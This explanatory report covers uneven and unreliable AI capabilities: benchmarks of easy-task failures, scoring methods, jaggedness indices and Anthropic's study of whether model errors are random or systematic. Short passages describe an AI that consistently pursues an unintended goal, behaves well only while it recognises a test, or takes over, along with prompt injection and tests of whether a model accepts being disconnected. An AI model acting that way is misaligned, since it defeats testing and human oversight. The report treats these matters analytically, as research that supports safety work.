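# What changes for AI alignment if very capable AI stays uneven and unreliable

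## What uneven and unreliable AI means

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are far better than people at some tasks and worse than most people at others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859 (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lean's developers and users certified the proof the day after its release (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Separate checks at the University of Waterloo also finished without errors, according to Michael Rubinstein's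 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In the same week, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of easy questions that leading models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the front mugs in a picture of coffee mugs have no steam. The answer is four, and models from several companies have got it wrong. The models that fail such questions may not be the ones that are best at mathematics, but the same contrast also appears within single models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three tries at each of several thousand picture questions, and the model solved 83% of those that depend on fine visual differences and 27.5% of those that require counting.

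Researchers use the term jaggedness for a profile of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human one. A spike is a task or field in which a system is far better than its general level, and the floor is its level on its weakest tasks. Many plans for advanced AI are based on the assumption that jaggedness will go away, so whether it lasts matters a good deal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend.

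### Uneven and unreliable are different faults

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at a task when someone repeats the task or changes it slightly. A system can be unreliable without being jagged, and vice versa, but people often confuse the two because both look like a clever system doing something stupid.

Suppose an office has three jobs (adding up invoices, summarising letters, and counting the mugs in a photograph) and its staff get each of them right 99 times in 100. System A gets every invoice and letter right and every photograph wrong. It is very jagged but perfectly reliable on the first two jobs, and once the office notices the problem, it can stop giving A photographs. System B gets each job right 90 times in 100, with random errors. B is not jagged, because it trails the staff by nine points on every job, but nobody can tell in advance which tenth of its work will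 be wrong. If a project needs ten such jobs in a row, all done correctly, B will finish it about 35 times in 100 (0.9 to the tenth power), compared with about 90 for the staff.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built something very like system A. The puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame, and the player slides them into order. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, and it then solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, the model made a few pointless moves and lost. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so another run would have gone the same way.

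The cause was the training data, in which hardly any solution starts from an almost finished board, although every solution passes through one. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 steps of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. Human learners fail in the opposite order, on hard boards first.

Real systems are both uneven and unreliable, and the boundary between the two depends on how finely tasks are divided. Kelly and colleagues call a model unreliable when it solves a question but then fails either a second attempt at it or a close variant. Failing a close variant could also be described as unevenness, with a very narrow weakness. For whoever supervises the system, the practical difference is whether it keeps failing on the same tasks. If it does, the supervisor can identify those tasks and avoid them. If the errors are random, every piece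 of work needs to be checked or done several times.

### The history of the idea, and why it is relative to humans

People noticed that AI's abilities were uneven long before language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for low-level perception, which people find effortless. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The phrase "jagged frontier" dates from a 2023 study of consultants working with AI, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. The frontier is the line between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person fall on different sides of it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, then popularised the idea as "jagged intelligence".

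In the Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the problem as a difficulty in predicting what AI can do. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at similar things, so an examiner who sees a student solve hard equations can assume that the student can also add. That assumption fails with AI. Mitchell's examples include models that did much worse on school arithmetic problems after researchers added an irrelevant remark about the size of some kiwis.

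All of this takes the human profile of abilities as the standard. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). People are uneven too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, as would one that surpassed people by the same margin at everything. Karpathy gives a reason to expect AI's profile to differ from the human one. In his December 2025 essay *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he contrasts brains, which evolution shaped for the survival of a tribe, with language models, which developers optimise to imitate text, collect rewards on puzzles and win users' approval. He concludes that building them is more like "summoning ghosts" than growing an animal.

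Morris and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which gives the model's distance from people in units of ordinary human variation. They cap this distance at some limit, for example three units either way, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these distances across tasks:

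J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the capped distance on task i, and z̄ is the average distance. In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 units above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a test of visual reasoning, so J was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 units above the human average, and J fell to 0.91.

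Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The cap of three also means that a proof nobody had found in 160 years counts no more than a performance in roughly the top 0.1%. As weak areas improve, the index will fall towards zero no matter how far ahead the strongest abilities get, yet some dangers depend on how strong those abilities are.

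### Where the unevenness comes from

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests four sources of lasting unevenness in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*.

The cause of unevenness with the clearest mechanism is that some tasks are easier to verify than others. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and correctly, as with a formal proof or code with good tests. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can mark, and the model makes many attempts. The program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make outputs like the successful ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with new problems. Nobody has to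 show the model a solution, so its skill isn't limited by that of human teachers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that models trained this way spontaneously start breaking problems into intermediate steps.

In another passage that Willison reproduces, Karpathy says this kind of practice requires that the model be able to start over, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Mathematics and programming meet all three requirements, while business strategy, one of Toner's examples, meets none because the results take years to arrive and no company can run the same decade twice. Without a reward signal, a model can improve at a task only through spillover from other training or by imitating human examples, and Karpathy expects such tasks to lag behind those a program can grade.

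That explains the Riemann proof well, but the coffee mugs less well. A count is as easy to mark as a sum, but somebody first has to supply the right answer for each picture, whereas Lean can check any proof without an answer key. Training on more pictures with answers might therefore close the gap, though Su and colleagues caution that only a training experiment could show whether it does.

Toner's next source of unevenness is context. A model works from the text and images it is given, and a code base is ideal because it is already text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the centre's finances. The colleague has to use several clumsy university portals, notice which guidance documents are out of date, and be on good enough terms with the right people to get an exception approved. None of this takes exceptional intellect, but very little of it can be put in a prompt.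 A system built to handle it at Georgetown would probably need rebuilding for another university.

Some AI systems also have to work where people want them to fail, such as a shop assistant on the open web or any military system. A research group that uses AI to analyse its own data doesn't have this problem. Attackers can plant instructions in the material a model reads, which is called prompt injection, and Toner thinks this is already holding back the wide use of AI agents. A model that is good enough for a laboratory may therefore not be good enough for a bank's public website.

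Toner's last source of jaggedness is the gap between cognitive and physical work. Many people now define human-level AI as AI that can do any cognitive task, often meaning anything a person could do remotely. Toner points out that an AI fitting this definition would already be very jagged. The border between cognitive and physical work is also blurry. Some materials research suits robots, which can mix a powder and measure its properties unattended. Toner's husband, a chemist, does a different kind, in which he builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. A senior colleague could advise him over video, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

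These causes would need different remedies. Missing rewards and missing examples come from training, which developers can change. Scattered context, attackers and physical work are part of the settings where people use AI, and a better model only partly removes them. Toner claims that these causes will be overcome at different times, not that any of them is permanent.

### The picture of evenly rising ability

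Much thinking about advanced AI instead assumes that ability rises as a single quantity, up to the human level and then past it. Toner's example is a chart from the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It plots computing power over time, and its right-hand axis marks GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high school student. The line then continues straight to an automated AI researcher.

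Several strategic conclusions depend on that line. One is that employers need not reorganise much, because "drop-in remote workers" able to do everything a human remote worker does will soon arrive. Another is that AI's present weaknesses hardly matter, because once AI can automate AI research it will fix them. A third is that, if all abilities rise together, it can make sense to wait for better AI before pushing hard to use it for alignment research or for defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Toner argues that if abilities rise unevenly, people should push on these uses now, because AI could otherwise be slow to become good at them.

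The same assumption shapes how people think about catastrophe. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. If AI ability rises along a single line, systems capable of a takeover and systems capable of the best safety research arrive at about the same time, and a single forecast of "human-level AI" covers both. If ability is uneven, they could arrive years apart, in either order.

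Toner grants that the people who expect unevenness to disappear may be right. Morris and colleagues think it will last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome every relative weakness. So far, some individual weaknesses have faded, but others have persisted through two years of very fast progress elsewhere. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions in plain text, have crossed out the statement on their website that ordinary people outperform every model they tested. But models still have trouble with the kind of picture task that Toner uses as an example. In 2024, models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six leading models of mid-2026 got every one of five puzzles about counting tangled loops wrong, while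 three people got them all right.

Progress could still be fast, and its effects large, even if AI stays uneven and unreliable. Toner thinks AI could eventually become better than people at most or all things, and could be very disruptive well before then. With uneven AI, the questions that deserve attention are in what order abilities arrive, how much time separates them, and how intensively people can use each one, since some abilities scale up a hundred-thousandfold with little effort while others remain laborious. Morris and colleagues likewise think that systems that are strong enough in certain fields could transform society long before their weakest abilities reach the human level, provided those abilities are still good enough for basic planning and memory.

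## Humanity's First Exam and the failure rate on easy tasks

Most tests of AI models consist of hard questions and give credit for a single right answer, so they show how good a model can be. To find out how bad it can be, a tester has to ask easy questions over and over. Google DeepMind does this in Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, which includes the question about steaming coffee mugs. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, an older test of expert knowledge.

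The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but need the same reasoning (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One seed shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The models had no web search, no code and no system prompt, so the results describe the models themselves, not the products companies build around them.

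### Two ways to count success

Testers who let a model try a question several times can score it in two ways. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. Pass^k is the share that it answers correctly in all k. If the model has the same chance p of being right each time, and the attempts are independent, then for a single question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

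pass^k = p^k

A model that is right 70% of the time scores 99% on pass@4 and 24% on pass^4. With more attempts, the first score approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

Which number matters depends on whether somebody can recognise a right answer. A mathematician who has Lean check every attempt at a proof needs only one success, and the failed attempts only use computing time. An office that lets a model enter invoices unchecked needs every attempt to succeed. This widens the unevenness that training produces, because people can use a model's best attempt on verifiable tasks but must accept its typical or worst attempt on others.

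Kelly and colleagues apply the strict measure to whole families and call it family pass^4. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. The models answered each question six times, though. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to take all 15 possible choices of four and calculate the share in which all four are right. A model with five right answers out of six would get a third of the credit for that question, since only five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong answer.

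On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. Each of the five also solved every family at least once. But when every answer had to be right, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Faisal gives 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although a Claude model found the Riemann proof. The weakest model passed only 18.6%, though it solved over 98% of families at least once.

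The press gave the models' ranking more attention than it deserves. With only 136 families, a score like Astra's could be off by four or five points in either direction by chance alone.

### The errors come in clusters

The leading models pass many more families than they would if their errors were random. Passing a family takes 16 right answers, and a model that is right 97% of the time with random errors would get all 16 with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.61. The reported 85.8% is close to 0.97⁴, or 0.885, but that is only the probability that such a model answers one question correctly four times in a row.

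They can do this because their errors cluster in a few families. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of its answers wrong, an average of 0.35 per set of 16. Only 7.6% of the sets contain any errors, so those sets average about 4.6 errors each (0.35 divided by 0.076). Random errors at the same rate would appear in about 30% of the sets, mostly one per set.

Astra is therefore dependable on most families, but on roughly one in thirteen it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. It is more like system A in the imaginary office, which fails at one particular job, than system B, which fails at random. But A always got its photographs wrong, while Astra gets most answers right even in its bad families. A user who tries a question from one of these families once or twice could easily conclude that the model has no problem with it.

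Clustering also changes what the error rate means for longer jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a 96 to 98% success rate can still fail most tasks that have many steps. This is right if the steps are all different. At 97% per step, the chance of getting through 23 of them is just under a half. But many office jobs repeat the same few steps every day. If errors cluster, most of those jobs will go well nearly every time, and a minority will go wrong constantly. Most users are then better off than if errors were spread evenly, and the rest at least have a good chance of noticing the failures.

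### Why the score is not an everyday failure rate

Because of how DeepMind chose the questions, we can't conclude from these results that the best AI fails about 2% of easy questions, or 8% if it has to be consistent.

Kelly and colleagues started from posts on X and Reddit in which users showed off a new model's silly mistakes. They built a trial set of 500 prompts from these posts, public lists of failures and elementary exams, and used it to identify 23 abilities, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote seed questions that each targeted a single ability. A seed had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and shocking for a leading model to fail. Five models from spring 2026 (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also tried each seed four times, and at least one of these attempts had to fail. The team wrote 321 seeds that met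 these conditions, and the finished exam uses 136 of them.

The last condition matters most, because a single wrong answer among the 20 that five models give in four attempts each is enough to let a question in. If these models get a question wrong once in a thousand attempts, it has about a 2% chance of getting in. At one error in a hundred the chance is 18%, and at one in ten it is 88%. The exam therefore contains few of the easy questions that models almost always answer correctly, and such questions could be the great majority of easy questions.

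Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one easy question in ten would pass such a filter, and that a model fails 3% of those and almost none of the others. It would then fail about 0.3% of easy questions overall. The real rate might be higher or lower, and the exam's results can't show which. To measure it, DeepMind would have to draw questions from ordinary use without first looking at how models did on them.

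The five models used for the filter included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. A single wrong answer from it could admit a question that stronger models answer easily, so the exam isn't a collection of the worst cases for the best models. The five also included only one OpenAI model. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the filter will have found fewer of OpenAI's weaknesses than of Google's or Anthropic's, which may partly explain why OpenAI placed first.

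DeepMind gave the seed questions to human raters, and every seed in the final exam had at least three of its four raters answer correctly. According to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The comparable figure for the models is 96 to 98%, also for single attempts, so the models are ahead even though the questions had to be ones that models had failed and most people had solved.

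The mug question is still absurd. People probably slip because they are bored or in a hurry, and most would count correctly if something depended on it, whereas a model might still miscount. But the exam doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people at easy tasks. Showing that would require people to also answer each family of questions 16 times, and it could be hard to find raters willing to do so.

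### Most of the errors are errors of sight

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas breaks these errors down further. The model misjudged a position, direction or path in the picture in 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects in 23%. Only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) include pictures, so the model gets questions with pictures wrong at least about twice as often as text questions.

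Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped a good deal on text and symbols but far less on pictures. A plausible explanation is that more reasoning can correct a slip in logic, because the model can still go over the premises, but cannot recover a detail the model missed in the image. A person in doubt can look again, and a model with access to code can do something similar by cropping and enlarging the picture. The exam did not allow this, so a finished product might do better than these scores suggest.

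This concentration makes such a system easier to supervise, because a person can check just the work that depends on pictures. But up to 27% of the errors came from something other than sight. These errors are rarer but harder to isolate, because the text-only part of the exam includes tasks, such as following an instruction not to do something, that come up in nearly every kind of work.

### What the jaggedness index can show

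The exam measures one side of unevenness, the floor. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues covers strengths as well. With only two tasks, it comes to half the difference between the model's two distances from the human average:

J = |z₁ − z₂| / 2

For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. The fall to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro is the main quantitative evidence that AI is becoming less uneven.

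The raw scores make this result look weaker. The mathematics test was the 2025 AIME, an American school contest with 15 questions. Human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the two models scored 13.20 and 14.25. A perfect score would be only 2.50 standard deviations above average, below the cap of three, so the newer model had almost no room left to improve. The visual test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, left more room, and the models rose from 41% to 75%, against a human average of 64.2%. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however capable it was at harder mathematics.

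The two distances also use different comparison groups. The models are compared in mathematics with people who enter a hard contest, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, and on puzzles with people in general. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would be much further ahead in mathematics, and both indexes would be higher.

The choice of tasks can reverse the trend. If testers added a third task, perhaps counting objects in pictures, on which both models were two standard deviations below people, the index would rise slightly from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one, instead of falling steeply. Morris and colleagues suggest several lists from which testers could take a fuller set of tasks. Psychologists' catalogues of mental abilities have ten to twenty broad headings, a US Department of Labor list has 232 work activities, and a European list has about 14,000 skills.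 They note that too few categories may hide spikes and dips. Adding one task would be far less likely to reverse the trend in an index of 232 activities, but the people compiling it would still have to decide how much each activity should count.

### A rising floor and a shrinking gap

When a weak ability improves, the index can fail to distinguish a rising floor, where the model gets better at its worst tasks, from a shrinking gap, where its performance on those tasks catches up with its performance on its best ones. In the invented case below, the floor rises but the gap doesn't shrink. All figures are in human standard deviations from the human average, and the last column applies the cap of three before calculating the index.

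| | Best task | Worst task | Gap | Index with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | +5 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| Newer model | +9 | +1 | 8 | 1 |

The newer model is above the human average even on its worst task, so people will see fewer stupid mistakes. But the real gap between its best and worst abilities has grown by a third, while the capped index has halved.

People deciding whether to hand over a job mainly need to know the floor, while people predicting which abilities will arrive first, and how long before the others, need to know the gap. Much of the argument about whether jaggedness will last comes from one side talking about floors and the other about gaps.

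Humanity's First Exam could in principle track the floor over time, and DeepMind has kept 432 of the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But a contest running until 15 December offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong, and DeepMind expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. If each version consists of whatever the latest models fail, scores could stay about the same for years while the floor rises steadily. To measure the rise, DeepMind would need to keep testing models on the old questions as well.

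### Reliability in agents

Tests that ask single questions miss most of what can go wrong when an AI system works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed from fields such as aviation, where engineers measure more than how often a system works, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total.

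Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with disturbances, such as a reworded request or a tool that fails. Predictability is whether its confidence is a good guide to its success, so that a user can tell which results to doubt. Safety here is whether it respects the limits set for it and how much damage it does when it fails. An agent can be good on some of these and bad on others. One that fails a tenth of its tasks but flags nearly all of those failures is far easier to work with than one that fails a twentieth and is equally confident in every result.

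The dimensions are useful because pass^k cannot separate reliability from accuracy. Since pass^k is p^k, anything that raises a model's success rate p raises it too. The Princeton group tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that the newer models were clearly more accurate, but that reliability had improved only a little, so the agents' failures had not become much more even or predictable.

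That is better evidence than the two-task index because it covers more models and more kinds of failure. But it predates the models at the top of DeepMind's exam, and the field is moving so fast that a trend measured through early 2026 may not hold at the end of the year.

### Whether the unevenness will last

Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that optimists about AI's abilities tend to judge it by its best performance and pessimists by its worst, each choosing the evidence that suits their view. A pessimist could instead argue that AI will have little impact even at what it does best, and an optimist could argue that even its worst performance is good enough to matter.

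The argument that unevenness will last starts from experience. Toner observes that models keep getting better while still being bad at some things, in ways that people find confusing. This has held through several generations of models. Toner's list of causes, from missing rewards in training to physical work, gives some reason to think it will continue.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Melanie Mitchell quotes in the Yale Review, traces the problem to how models learn. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that they generalise much worse than people. He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. If he is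 right, developers can improve a model on any particular weakness by training on it, but the model will improve little on other tasks, and new weaknesses will keep appearing where it hasn't been trained. The clusters in DeepMind's exam are consistent with this view but don't prove it, since a model could have a few blind spots for other reasons.

Models have improved very fast, however, on some tasks they used to do badly. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the visual puzzles that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its negative score, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without stating the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot handle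 anything new. But although GPT-6 Astra had largely overcome that famous weakness, it failed most of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, which look much more elementary to a person.

The argument that AI will fix its own weaknesses through research is more convincing for some weaknesses than for others. To fix miscounting, an automated researcher could generate millions of pictures with a known number of objects, train on them and measure the result the same day. The failures in Humanity's First Exam are nearly all of this kind, since each question has a short answer that is plainly right or wrong. If AI research speeds up greatly, these failures may not last long.

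The argument is much weaker for tasks without a clear right answer, and there is some sign that the remaining gaps are shifting to those tasks. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the phrase "jagged frontier", wrote in 2025 about "Jagged AGI", meaning AI that is superhuman in enough fields to change how people work but unreliable enough to need human experts. In November 2026 he reported that the gaps were now more in taste and judgment than in simple errors. This is one experienced user's impression, and models still make simple errors on the exam, but it counts against the view that unevenness will always mean silly mistakes.

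It counts just as much against the view that unevenness is ending. An automated researcher trying to improve a model's judgment needs some way to tell good judgment from bad, and it may have to rely on its own, which is the ability in question. It could ask people, but they are slow and they disagree, or it could wait to see how decisions turn out, which can take years. Meanwhile, the abilities that a program can grade would keep improving as fast as before.

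So it seems most likely that AI's worst performance will improve, but that it will stay better at tasks a machine can check than at tasks that take judgment. That gap may even widen. Mistakes like the one with the mugs would become rare. The remaining weaknesses would be harder to notice, because anyone who looks at the picture can see a miscount, while a poor choice of research direction can look sensible to everyone except an expert, and sometimes to the expert too.

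## Anthropic's experiment on whether AI errors are random or systematic

An AI system may fail at a task in the same way every time or in a different way each time. The difference hardly matters when the task is counting mugs, but it does when the system runs a company's computers. Repeated identical failures there could mean that the system is pursuing an aim nobody intended, while failures that vary from run to run look more like accidents.

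Much of the fear of misaligned AI is about an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal. In the standard example, the owner of a paperclip company tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments that might stop it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

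Whether errors are more likely to be random or systematic affects which safety work is worth doing. If errors are mostly random, engineers can run a task several times and compare the results, because independent runs will seldom go wrong in the same way. Enough testing before release will also show roughly what to expect afterwards. Neither method helps much against a model with a consistent wrong aim. Its runs will agree with one another, and if it recognises a test, it may behave well until the test is over. Developers would then need to identify that aim, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings, and limit the damage the model could do if they have misjudged it.

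### The hot mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher now at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that inconsistency was the more likely problem. In his blog post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he questioned the paperclip story's assumption that a more intelligent machine will also be more coherent, so that everything it does serves one well-defined goal. He wrote that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage themselves. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent.

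To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

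This is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood that question differently. People also find it easier to see a single purpose in something simple. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

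He also raised a difficulty that matters more for safety. An agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. If ability grows tenfold while the fraction falls from a half to a fifth, the agent becomes four times as effective. A largely incoherent agent can therefore be dangerous, though whether it could take over is a separate question.

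### How Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistency

A footnote to the 2023 post restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, two standard components of error in statistics. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. An archer's error is mostly bias if the arrows land close together but left of the target, and mostly variance if they scatter all around it.

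Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, turned this into an experiment during a fellowship programme at Anthropic in the summer of 2025. They used the usual decomposition and gave a name to the share of error that comes from variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error incoherence = Variance / Error

An error incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. The ratio does not measure the size of the error.

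The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also tried to fix 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, where small programs called unit tests check each fix. Finally, they answered questions about their own behaviour, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

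Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question or problem. For the multiple-choice tests, they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes both sensitivity to the prompt and chance. In the main GPQA results, the leading models had to give a probability for every option instead of choosing one letter, so their answers could reflect uncertainty.

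They also trained small models of their own, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These models learned to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a bowl in four dimensions,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The training data contained 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. Each model then had to take 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Hägele and colleagues wanted to see whether growing models first learn where to go or first learn to get there reliably.

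### Longer reasoning, larger models and combined answers

The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held for every task and leading model. To check that the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length. The longer half was almost as accurate as the shorter half, but variance made up a much larger share of its error. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions.

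Developers offer a setting for how much reasoning a model may do. Raising it improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning doesn't seem harmful in itself. When a model spends unusually long on a question without being told to, that may be a sign that it hasn't found a workable approach.

The results on model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on the easy groups and less consistent on the hardest. Larger Gemma 3 models from Google, which were tested from 1 to 27 billion parameters, were more consistent in four of the five groups and slightly less consistent in the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size, even in the hardest group. Reasoning length predicted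 the consistency of errors much better than model size did.

In the optimizer experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so their remaining errors were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But these models always chose the most probable next digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path, and the variance must come from differences between starting points. This is closer to unevenness than to unreliability, as with the tile-sliding model that always lost when it started one move from the solution.

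The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance both start at 0.10, averaging 32 answers cuts variance to about 0.003, total error from 0.20 to about 0.10, and error incoherence from 50% to 3%. Averaging is less useful for agents, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone, so agents can't repeat them and average the results.

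### Why a better model can score as more incoherent

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability p. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model's average score is p and the target is 1, so

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

Error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On such a question, error incoherence equals the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 0.1. A model therefore scores as more incoherent as it improves, until it makes no errors and the ratio is undefined.

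The paper's measures behave similarly. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer. If there are two options and the model puts all its probability on one of them each time, both components double and the ratio is still p. Their SWE-bench measure also gives p for any single unit test. The main figures for multiple-choice questions use a measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, which makes the ratio rise even faster. The ratio is then p / (1 − p) when p is below one half, and almost exactly 1 when p is above it.

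| Accuracy p | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence | Log-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 | about 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | about 1 |

These figures assume that the model commits to one answer. A model that reports a 60% chance of one answer and 40% of the other in every run has no variance, even though it is unsure. Because the GPQA test used probabilities, the link with accuracy is weaker there. How much weaker depends on how consistently the models reported their doubts.

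Over a whole set of questions marked right or wrong, error incoherence is the chance that the model will succeed if we pick one of its failures at random and let it try that question again.

This also helps explain the mixed results on size. A small model might be right half the time on each of ten easy questions, giving it an error incoherence of 0.5. A larger model might get nine of them right every time and the tenth wrong every time, perhaps because of a misconception. Its error incoherence would be 0, although it is far more accurate. On ten hard questions, the small model might fail every time and the larger one half the time on each, so error incoherence would rise from 0 to 0.5. Qwen3 followed this pattern. As model size increased, its errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones. The rise in incoherence on hard questions may mostly reflect larger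 models beginning to get them right.

### The criticisms and Sohl-Dickstein's reply

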